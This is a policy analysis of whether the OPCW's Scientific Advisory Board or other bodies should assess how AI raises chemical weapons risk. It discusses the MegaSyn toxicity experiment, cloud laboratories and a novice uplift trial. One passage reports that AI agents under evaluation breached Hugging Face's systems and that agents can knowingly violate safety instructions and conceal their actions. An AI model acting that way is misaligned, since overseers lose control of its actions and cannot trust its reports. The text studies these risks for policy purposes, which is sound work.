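A harder test would come if the advisers found that a model from a leading American or Chinese company gave substantial help to someone seeking a chemical weapon. The OPCW's members might then treat the finding as part of their existing political disputes. Wang Daxue, a senior Chinese arms control official, told a side event at the 2025 Conference that the organisation showed "a growing tendency toward politicization and division" and that members were increasingly resorting to votes, according to China Daily (2025). The British statement of November 2026 gives a more hopeful example: the Council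 had just unanimously supported a revised budget and better capacity for analysing biological toxins. Both accounts can be true, because members can still agree on practical measures even when accusations against particular states divide them. They are therefore more likely to accept the authority of a joint finding about how AI is changing chemistry in general than of one that implicates a particular company or state.

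### Secrets, laboratories and contacts

A new international body for AI and chemical weapons would need years to acquire some of the things that the OPCW already has.

One advantage of the OPCW is its experience with secrets. Assessing this risk properly means handling dangerous details, such as which molecules a model proposed and whether its advice would have worked. The OPCW has handled sensitive information about chemical plants since 1997. Its Deputy Director-General described a "stringent regime" for handling such information in OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). Under the rules, states must disclose enough to show that they are complying, and the organisation must protect what they disclose.

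However, the regime exists to protect what states hand over under the treaty. An AI company would be sharing its safety test results voluntarily and would want its own guarantees. The OPCW could probably offer these by agreement. If it had to change the confidentiality rules in the treaty itself, that might be harder, because Article XV excludes two sections of the Confidentiality Annex from the quicker procedure for making changes.

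The second asset is the network of laboratories that the OPCW has designated to analyse samples. In his 2025 response, Arias singled out two, the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Dutch research organisation TNO. Both study drugs that act on the central nervous system, including the chemical traces left by different methods of synthesis. Laboratories like these can judge whether a model's statements about a toxic chemical are correct, which a software company's own staff may find difficult. The working group wanted the laboratories to help find AI models that could assist in analysing samples and to check independently what those models can do. The group did not recommend asking them to review a model's answers for signs of danger, but that would be a modest step.

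Members can extend this network when they agree on a need. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the United Kingdom backed a draft decision to create a network of laboratories for biological toxins, which was part of the package that the Council supported unanimously. Supporters of the treaty route could imagine a similar network for evaluating AI in chemistry. But the precedent is only partial, because toxins already fall within the OPCW's remit and AI models do not.

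The third asset is working relationships. Every member has a national authority for the treaty, which can pass a warning to police, customs and companies. The OPCW's inspectors also visit chemical plants regularly, and the revised budget for 2027 provides for 241 industry inspections. The businesses that might matter most for automated chemistry are few by comparison. The working group cited a count of 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories, made by the research organisation RAND. The OPCW could contact all of them with very little staff time. The group thought this could encourage them to check their customers, learn which chemicals states control, and set up ways to spot suspicious requests.

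Earlier outreach to chemists has had lasting results. A previous working group on education led the OPCW to create a permanent advisory board on education and outreach, whose members played a key role in writing The Hague Ethical Guidelines for the responsible practice of chemistry. Although such guidelines will not stop someone intent on poisoning people, they can help honest employees recognise a suspicious order.

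These assets are all most useful for the chemistry. They would help the OPCW judge an AI model's answers, but they do not give it the right to query the model. The argument from existing assets therefore depends on the cooperation of companies that the treaty does not bind.

### States with no testing body of their own

Few governments can test an advanced AI model for dangerous capabilities. The others depend on what foreign companies and governments choose to tell them. A shared assessment would give them information they could use without first building a testing institute of their own.

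The need may grow as laboratory equipment becomes cheaper. Arias wrote in 2025 that wider access to digital fabrication tools could advance research in regions where traditional equipment is scarce, and that states should monitor this access for misuse. If he is right, some of the countries that gain new chemical capabilities will be those least able to assess the risks for themselves.

The treaty body also brings in people a national institute would not. The seven Board members whose terms ended in 2025 came from Argentina, Britain, China, France, the Philippines, Russia and South Africa, and the chair that year was the Filipino scientist Imee Su Martinez. This breadth can change what the experts study. Arias encouraged the Board to concentrate on cheap, widely available detectors useful in as many countries as possible, which might not be a priority at a rich government's defence laboratory.

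Civil society groups want inclusion to go further. Emad Kiyaei of AiXist and Animesh Roul of the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict, a research organisation in New Delhi, addressed the 2025 Conference on behalf of the CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental organisations. Their *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) asked for a place for civil society in working groups, training and follow-up to conferences, and for dedicated funding to make this possible. They argued that civil society supplies technical expertise, early warning and accountability. They also have an interest in the outcome, since their own organisations could receive some of the funding.

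The treaty body is less inclusive in practice than in principle. The working group drew on 14 countries, so 179 members of the treaty had no national in it. A country with no testing body can also read a report from Britain's AI Security Institute as easily as one from the treaty body in The Hague, provided the institute publishes it.

A treaty body can give its member governments a say in which questions are studied. A government in Africa or South America may care more about a common pesticide than about an exotic nerve agent, and the OPCW gives it a recognised way to raise that concern. Arias asked the Board to cover pesticides in its survey for the next Review Conference. But hearing from more governments can also shift the work away from misuse. Many developing countries want training and access to technology from the OPCW, and advisers who respond to them may spend less time measuring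 how AI could help a poisoner.

### Assessment alone, or standards as well

Supporters of the treaty route disagree about how much the OPCW should do. The European Union is among the more cautious. Speaking for the EU, Attas told the Council that experts should monitor and assess AI thoroughly and continuously, and offered money for work that would "inform future policy discussions and decisions". Attas did not ask the OPCW to set standards for AI or certify software. Ukraine aligned itself with this position. Britain wants more change, but to the OPCW's own inspections, and sees the 2028 Review Conference as a chance for "substantial reform" of verification.

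Civil society has asked for more. In their *NGO Statement* to the 2024 Conference, Roul and Kiyaei (2024) said that the OPCW "should establish standards for transparency and accountability in AI deployment" and urged member states to agree international norms on how chemical industries may use AI. A year later, Kiyaei and Roul repeated the call for norms but no longer asked the OPCW itself to set standards. Instead, they asked the States Parties to support transparency measures, mainly for autonomous and military systems. This change makes the proposal more realistic, because governments have powers over companies that the OPCW lacks.

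Another proposal is for the OPCW to encourage open research and the transparent sharing of AI tools, with ethical safeguards. Sharing would help poorer countries and let outsiders check the results. But nobody can withdraw a tool that predicts toxicity once it is public, so the proposal still needs to specify which tools should stay closed.

Qatar has called for clear international standards, though its embassy's account does not specify who should write them. The working group goes further by suggesting that the OPCW contribute to certification standards, though another body could issue and enforce them. Aziz goes furthest and argues in Modern Diplomacy that the treaty should evolve to govern AI tools for designing and synthesising chemicals, as well as the chemicals themselves.

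These positions differ greatly in what they require. The Board can keep assessing AI under its present mandate. The OPCW could probably also help draft voluntary guidance, as it did for chemists with The Hague Ethical Guidelines. Binding rules for AI tools would almost certainly need a full amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is very hard to pass. Within 30 days of the proposal's circulation, at least 65 of the 193 members would have to support considering it. At a special amendment conference, at least 97 would then have to vote in favour and none against, so a single government that wanted to protect its AI industry could block the amendment. Finally, every state that had voted in favour would have to ratify the text.

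## The case for doing the assessment elsewhere

If governments are unlikely ever to give the OPCW powers over AI software, its advisers may not be the right people to assess what that software can do. Those who prefer another venue can accept that the Scientific Advisory Board understands the chemistry. Their concerns are who owns the AI models, what else the models can do, who is able to test them, and how much sensitive information a report written for 193 governments would reveal.

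### Companies hold the models

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, but the relevant software belongs to companies or is open-source and free for anyone to copy. The OPCW working group found chemical synthesis-planning tools in cloud services, automated laboratories, free programs and packages that firms run on their own computers.

American officials have tended to look to industry. In 2023 a board of independent experts advising the State Department warned that the US government had no consensus on how to handle the combined risks of AI and biotechnology. It recommended closer partnerships with biotechnology companies and joint preparation with allies, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a senior Pentagon official, told a London conference in October 2026 that advanced AI and automated chemistry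 were rapidly lowering the barriers to chemical weapons. She called collaboration with industry her team's "highest priority", the Ministry of Defence reported.

Treaty advocates reply that states can bind companies. Each member of the treaty must prohibit people and firms on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), an expert group created by the UN General Assembly. Both countries belong to the treaty. If the Board convinced their governments that a class of AI tools needed controls, the two governments could impose those controls on most of the relevant companies.

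This reply is legally correct. Advisers also don't need authority over a company to assess its product. But they do need access to the product, and here the objection is stronger, because the treaty gives the OPCW no right to examine a model. Google DeepMind and IBM took part in its expert meeting in April 2024, but attending a meeting is a much smaller commitment than providing an unreleased model for testing.

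Open-source models are a problem for every venue, because once a developer has released one, a national testing institute is as powerless as the OPCW. This makes testing before release more valuable, and only developers and the outsiders they give access to can do that testing. The argument about the wrong addressee is therefore a fairly strong argument about access, though a weak legal one.

### One model, several dangers

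A general-purpose model that can explain a chemical reaction can usually also write code and answer questions about viruses. A company deciding whether to release it has to judge these abilities together, partly because the same filters and account checks control access to all of them. Anthropic, for example, uses a single threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold.

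A body of chemists could also miss failures that have nothing to do with chemistry. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal) breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which found that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. A chemist could check all of a model's answers about nerve agents and still not know whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

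Supporters of the treaty route can answer that someone still needs to be responsible for the chemical part of the problem. Much of the software that worries chemists is specialised. The OPCW group described a widely cited experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. An institute that concentrates on the largest chatbots might never test such a tool. The UN panel argues that evaluators should examine a whole system as people use it, including its tools, setting and users. In chemistry, that could mean a model connected to an automated laboratory.

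Assessors also tend to overlook chemistry when they combine it with biology. In its preliminary report, the UN panel lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. But the entry mentions chemistry only in its heading and discusses only bioengineered agents and pandemics. This emphasis is defensible, since a pandemic could kill far more people than a poison, but it leaves a government worried about poisons with nothing to use.

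The OPCW could not decide whether a general-purpose model is safe overall, and nobody has seriously proposed that it should. But the advocates' reply holds for the narrower question of chemical weapons.

### The other assessors

Several bodies already assess AI or chemical risks. They differ in whom they serve and in what they can do about a bad result.

| Venue | What it assesses | For whom | Power to act |
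|---|---|---|---|
| AI security institutes | Dangerous capabilities of advanced models | Their own governments | Advice to governments and developers |
| AI developers | Their own models | Themselves, with some results made public | Can withhold or restrict a model |
| Frontier Model Forum | Risks and good practice across the industry | Mainly AI companies | None of its own; companies act individually |
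| International AI Safety Report | Published evidence on general-purpose AI | Governments | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Published evidence on non-military AI | All UN members | None; informs a UN dialogue |
| Australia Group | Exports that could help chemical or biological weapons programmes | 42 countries and the European Union | Members control their own exports |

The AI security institutes have the best claim to do the assessment instead, because they test models themselves. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covered chemistry and biology together. In January 2025 the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, issued draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. The institute advised developers to watch for signs such as irregular computing workloads and the use of remote or automated services for sensitive tasks. The OPCW's working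 group drew on this guidance when compiling its own signs of misuse.

The institutes also have an international network, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China, India or Russia. The UN panel counts the network among several useful venues that are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". A government outside the network can read what the institutes publish but has no say in what they test.

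Unlike any of the public bodies, an AI company can keep a dangerous model off the market by not releasing it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. But the company sets the threshold, runs the test and loses revenue if the model fails. It can also change its rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

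The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, works on good practice, standards, research and information sharing. The OPCW's group reported that one of the Forum's central concerns is that general-purpose models could make chemical weapons easier to design. The Forum can spread a good safeguard quickly among its members, but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

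The International AI Safety Report is a research review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts wrote the second edition, which appeared on 3 February 2026 with 1,451 references, and over 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), quotes the report as finding that several companies strengthened the safeguards on their 2025 models because tests "could not exclude the possibility" that the models could help novices with biological or chemical weapons. This is a serious warning, but failing to rule out such help does not measure the danger.

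The objection that better assessors exist is strongest for testing, because developers and institutes can query a model directly and the OPCW cannot. The objection is much weaker for bodies that review published evidence, since they do the same kind of work as the OPCW's group with less attention to chemistry.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel is the alternative most like the Scientific Advisory Board, because it too offers nearly every state a shared account. The General Assembly created it in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in their personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. United Nations records show that the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them from February 2026 to February 2029. The United States and Paraguay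 voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

The panel weakens the claim that only a treaty body can be inclusive. Its members come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), while the OPCW's working group drew on 14. The panel includes scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Although it requires broad consensus to include a finding, it published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. Its role is scientific, not regulatory, according to UN News (2026), and its work feeds into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that was due to open in Geneva five days after the report.

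But the panel's mandate has a gap where the OPCW is strongest. Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to the non-military domain, and the panel has concluded that its mandate excludes chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military. The panel could therefore study a terrorist's use of AI to make a poison but not an army's, although the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to both.

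The panel has also given no sign that chemistry is a priority. The subjects it has named for future briefs include the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, though it may add others. A more comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Unless that report covers chemistry in much more depth, advocates of the treaty route can fairly say that the UN panel does not provide the assessment they want.

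### The Australia Group

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement through which countries coordinate export controls on goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It began in 1985, after a UN investigation into the war between Iran and Iraq found that buyers had obtained precursor chemicals and equipment from several Western states, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). It first covered only chemical weapons, and later added biological weapons and a wide range of related equipment and technology.

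Expert discussion in this group can lead to controls without a treaty amendment. Members keep common lists of sensitive items, and each government decides whether to license a particular export. If members became worried about a certain kind of synthesis software, they could agree to list it, and a firm in any country that adopted the change would then need a licence to sell it abroad. The OPCW's schedules have no equivalent. Many countries outside the group also use its lists, and Albania and Montenegro formally committed to its rules in 2025.

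So far the group has published very little about AI. Its 2025 plenary statement (Australia Group, 2025) lists emerging technology among the subjects members discuss. The chair's statement on the June 2026 meeting in Paris (Australia Group, 2026) is more specific. Participants discussed novel ways to produce chemicals, the convergence of chemistry and biology, and controls on technology that can be transferred without shipping anything, for example by sending a file. On AI, the statement records only that they discussed it and "noted both its benefits and risks", and it gives no estimate of how large the risks are. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, argues that the group should give this work priority, but alongside the chemical and biological treaties and not in place of them.

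The Australia Group's weakness is its membership. In its 2026 statement, the group named Russia and Iran among the countries whose activities concern it. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and neither is likely to accept the group's judgement of what AI adds to the danger. Countries that want easier access to chemical technology also object to export controls, as China's and India's statements at the OPCW show. The group can act on an assessment better than the Scientific Advisory Board can, but it would have great difficulty persuading the rest of the world that the assessment was fair.

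### Washington's objections

Any international venue has to take account of the United States, where much of the AI industry is based. The current administration opposes global governance of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. Digital Watch reported that the United States then requested the recorded vote on the UN panel's members and objected strongly to the panel's creation.

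A year later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government accepted some international contact. On 25 September 2026 it announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

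These moves mostly fit the earlier objections. The US government has agreed to talk to its main rival and has obtained promises from its own companies, but no other government has a vote in either arrangement. Talks between the two countries that produce nearly all the leading models could do a lot to reduce the risk, but they would not give the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention any account of it.

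China has been building a more formal alternative. The chair's statement from its 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference backed an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). In its latest yearbook, SIPRI judged that many international conversations about AI, peace and security were still exploratory. States that want an answer on chemistry soon may therefore not get one from a new body.

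American policy is less of an obstacle for the OPCW than for the UN panel. The United States supported the OPCW's working group on AI even while it was resisting the panel in New York. It says it objects to international control of AI, but it does not seem to object to advice about chemistry under a treaty it joined in 1997. That might change if the OPCW started to certify AI software, which would be much closer to what Kratsios said his government rejected.

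### What a public report gives away

A report on AI and chemical weapons has to be specific to be useful, but the specific parts may also help people who want to make or use such weapons. Several of the working group's recommendations have this problem. The proposed list of software vendors, if published, would make it easier for an attacker to find the software, and someone planning an attack could use the misuse indicators to learn what to avoid. The members also wanted to look for "blind spots" in the verification system, and anyone who found a description of one could exploit it.

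Delay worsens the hazard more in chemistry than in computer security. When AI models found long-hidden flaws in widely used software in 2026, the UN panel described how developers limited access to the models to a select group of organisations. This is meant to let defenders repair a program before attackers learn of the flaw. The OPCW has no such quick repair. Even an uncontested addition to the schedules takes about a year, and it does not make the chemical less toxic.

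Treaty advocates can reply that the OPCW is used to keeping secrets and need not publish everything. The working group's public report describes types of software and laboratory without explaining how to misuse them. Other venues also have to decide what to publish. AI companies publish some of their safety results, and anyone can read the Australia Group's control lists. Scientists are still working out their own rules, and in 2025 the US National Academies brought together journal editors and professional societies to discuss how to publish computer models of biological agents and organisms without helping someone to misuse them.

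This reply is good enough for a general report but less convincing for a detailed assessment, because secrecy removes part of the treaty route's appeal. Details shared with all 193 governments would also reach those that others accuse of using chemical weapons. If only the advisers can read the details, most governments have to trust the conclusion, much as they would a foreign institute's finding. They may still prefer to trust a board drawn from every region, but the difference is smaller than advocates suggest.

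### Advisers who use other people's tests

A middle position is for other bodies to test the models and for the treaty's advisers to work out what the results mean for chemical weapons. A company or an institute would test whether a model gives accurate help with dangerous chemistry, then share the results with the OPCW in confidence. Chemists at the OPCW's designated laboratories could check the model's answers. The Scientific Advisory Board would then consider questions that a software tester has little reason to ask, such as whether the chemicals are outside the schedules, whether an inspector would notice anything, and whether states should declare more than they do now. Governments would receive the conclusions without the dangerous detail.

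The OPCW already relies on some assessment done elsewhere. Its working group used outside research for its account of misuse, including the American institute's draft guidance and a SIPRI paper on the export-control problems that remotely operated laboratories create. The OPCW also has working contacts with at least one of the rival venues, since a researcher from its laboratory and an official who works on Syria both addressed the Australia Group in June 2026. The UN panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, which could ask it to prepare a brief on AI and chemistry with the Board's help, though the panel would have to leave out military programmes.

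This arrangement answers most of the objections about testing and leaves governments with a common source of advice. But the Board would depend on what others choose to send. A company could share a reassuring result and withhold a worrying one, and the Board might never find out. Most of the evidence would probably come from a few countries, so a Russian or Iranian delegate could dismiss the conclusions as Western findings published under the OPCW's name.

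Rules could reduce both problems. Testers could agree in advance which questions a test must answer, report failures along with successes, and let someone other than the developer repeat the work. This would not require a treaty amendment, but the OPCW would have to issue an invitation, which it has not yet done. In its recommendation on partnerships with AI developers, the working group does not ask for their test results.

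## What AI adds to chemical weapons risk, and who can measure it

Some people who worry about AI and chemical weapons have in mind software that designs new poisons, while others are thinking of a chatbot that coaches a beginner or a robotic laboratory for hire. Each of these affects a different stage of developing a weapon, and measuring them takes different kinds of expertise. In every case the measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as textbooks and search engines. The work is at an early stage, and *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) was still setting out a research agenda for the subject.

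### Five stages

To carry out a chemical attack, someone has to form the idea, choose or design a chemical, get the ingredients and equipment, make enough of the chemical, and deliver it to the victims.

| Stage | What AI might change | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Explains published science to people who could not follow it before | Good that models can do this; weak that it makes attacks more likely |
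| Design | Proposes new toxic molecules | One famous computer experiment; nobody made or tested the molecules |
| Acquisition | Finds ingredients outside existing controls, or lets a hired laboratory supply them | Mostly reasoning about what the software could do |
| Production | Replaces some practical skill with advice or robots | Studies of automated laboratories, and a large trial in biology |
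| Delivery | Helps to control drones or other automated systems | Thin; experts name the concern more often than they measure it |

Would-be attackers have rarely lacked ideas for chemical weapons, since the best-known nerve agents are decades old. General-purpose AI can produce laboratory instructions, answer technical questions and help troubleshoot experiments, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report. But the report's experts were very uncertain how much this raises the actual risk, because making such weapons involves many practical difficulties.

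Most government controls, such as export licences and customs checks, apply at the acquisition stage. The OPCW's working group suggested that AI could find ways to make known agents from ingredients outside the treaty's schedules, but it did not estimate how likely this is. Chemists could investigate this possibility with open-source route-planning software, without access to any company's chatbot.

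Some attacks require few of the usual steps in making and delivering a chemical weapon. An attacker who uses chlorine needs no new molecule and may not have to produce anything, because industry already makes chlorine in bulk. The working group also listed cyber threats to chemical facilities among its security concerns. A hacker who caused a release at a plant would not have to make or transport any poison. An expert who tested only a chatbot's knowledge of nerve agents would miss that danger.

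### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

The best-known evidence on design is the drug-discovery experiment cited by the OPCW's working group, which Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described in March 2022. Urbina worked for an American company that used AI to look for medicines. Its model, MegaSyn, normally avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a security conference in Switzerland, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules predicted to be more toxic, according to *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. The researchers then stopped the experiment and locked the results away.

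The exercise was close to the company's normal work. Its scientists had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They had not given the software the exact structure of VX, so finding VX in the results is some evidence that the method can find real poisons. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from co-author Filippa Lentzos's university, King's College London, presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

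But nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules. A model predicted that they would be toxic, and such predictions can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those in the model's training data. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that a chemist could make the substance, that it would survive storage, or that anyone could spread it. The experimenters were also professionals using their own software, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

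The experiment is strong evidence that generating candidates has become easy, but it shows almost nothing about the later stages. Its importance therefore depends on whether attackers were ever short of candidates.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo struggled

In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, university-trained scientists, and front companies that could buy chemicals and equipment. It did not need to discover anything, because German chemists had first made sarin in 1938 and the basic chemistry had long been in print. The cult built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as planned and had leaks and accidents.

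The cult still killed about 20 people and injured thousands in two sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. But the sarin used on the subway was impure because the cult had made it in a hurry, and the attackers spread it by crude means. Purer sarin and a better method of delivery could have killed many more.

These troubles match the barriers that the OPCW's working group described. One is tacit knowledge, which chemists acquire by finding out why a reaction fails, improving it and then scaling it up. Another is access to ingredients and specialised equipment. Aum used money to overcome much of the access problem but never fully acquired the tacit knowledge.

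Aum would have gained very little from software that proposed new nerve agents, but an AI system that could diagnose a failing process might have helped it a great deal. For a group like this, the relevant uplift is how much AI helps trained chemists who are stuck, which may be quite different from how much it helps a novice.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that tacit knowledge is such a strong barrier, and argue that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb years before modern chatbots existed. His case makes the overall danger look greater, but it does not show that AI adds more to it. He succeeded with older sources, so AI might have saved him time without changing the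 outcome. It could matter more for less patient people who would otherwise give up.

A bomb is also an imperfect comparison because someone who makes a nerve agent has to survive handling it and then find a way to spread it. Brent and McKelvey's example is a good reason to doubt that a lack of tacit knowledge stops everyone, but judging by Aum's record, it probably limits what even a well-funded group can do.

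### Laboratories for hire

Automated laboratories might change this, because they take over some of the practical work. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a customer uses a cloud laboratory. The customer creates a profile, usually with personal details, an affiliation and a means of payment, then plans an experiment in the provider's software. The customer may send in samples or use the provider's stock of materials. Robots carry out the experiment while the customer follows the data, often in near-real time, and may adjust the instructions. The provider then supplies the results and sometimes ships the products.

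When cloud labs were new, Ireland (2022) wrote in *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science — they're here* that two of them in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card "pay and play". In practice a provider can refuse a customer, but Brockmann and colleagues warn that limited screening might not deter someone who can hide their identity and intentions. A front company like those Aum used could probably supply a plausible affiliation.

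RAND's April 2025 survey of 15 cloud laboratory organisations recorded each one's size, number of instruments, location and field of science, according to Longterm Wiki's *Documenting Cloud Labs*. The researchers also discussed how bad actors could use such laboratories to develop chemical or biological weapons. But to find out whether a provider would notice a disguised order, someone would have to place one as a test, with the authorities' knowledge. The exercises that the OPCW's working group recommended could include such tests.

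Brockmann and colleagues think cloud laboratories could help mainly with developing and testing a weapon. Large-scale production and turning a chemical into a usable weapon would remain major hurdles, and they consider it highly unlikely that anyone could produce military quantities in a cloud laboratory without detection. A state with a small research team could gain a lot of development capacity and might hide its orders behind a real university. A terrorist group might need fewer qualified people and less time for testing.

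This is reassuring about mass attacks but less so about murder. Brockmann and colleagues also note that a customer could hide small amounts of a toxic agent among other experimental products, and an assassin needs only a small amount. Any estimate of the risk from automated laboratories therefore has to specify the kind of attack.

Brockmann and colleagues also found limits in the technology itself. Users still needed laboratory experience to define an experiment properly and anticipate where it might fail. Remote users could not watch the experiment in person and catch mistakes early, and robots could not perform every technique. AI tools for chemistry also had little data on failed experiments, data that a group in Aum's position would have wanted.

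Their paper dates from May 2025, and some of these limits may already have weakened, especially in self-driving laboratories. The OPCW's working group wrote in 2026 that AI agents can coordinate several stages of design, evaluation and optimisation with little human guidance. That affects troubleshooting, the part of tacit knowledge that matters most here. But the group relied largely on reviews of legitimate research, in which skilled scientists set up the equipment and chose the goals. The reviews are good evidence that automation saves experts time, but weaker evidence that it can replace them.

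The working group pointed out that when a customer combines route-planning software with a remote laboratory, officials who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may see only part of what the customer is doing. But a remote laboratory can keep a digital record of every instruction, which a secret workshop would not. Whether this makes an attacker easier to catch depends on what the provider records and whether anyone checks it.

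A cloud laboratory might have helped Aum work out a more reliable process for making sarin, but it could not have secretly made tonnes of it. Automation has probably weakened the barrier at the development stage much more than at the production stage.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving AI to some people but not others and comparing what each group can do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

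The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups took safety training and a short course on using AI, but received no other instruction. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

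The trial's main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trial leaves open whether AI made a difference. There were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they observed without AI, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

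The other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

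The models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for that task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can convey tacit knowledge, such as how to hold and move things. Experts had thought that learning to grow cells would depend heavily on hands-on teaching, but far more people than expected learned it even without AI, so outsiders can evidently misjudge which skills are hard to learn.

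The trial is a good model for measuring uplift, but its numbers do not transfer easily to chemical weapons. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, whereas a serious mistake with a nerve agent could kill a novice before a second attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not cover acquisition. It also tested novices, while Aum's chemists had degrees and needed more advanced help.

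The result is also old by AI standards. Participants had access to the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in its final weeks, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues caution against using their findings as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

Research on hacking shows how quickly a null result can become outdated. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers found no statistically significant uplift. In June 2026, however, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available in April had made hacking skills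 "much more broadly available" than the models of 2025 had. Chemistry may change more slowly, because someone or something still has to handle the materials, but uplift trials still need repeating whenever the models improve substantially.

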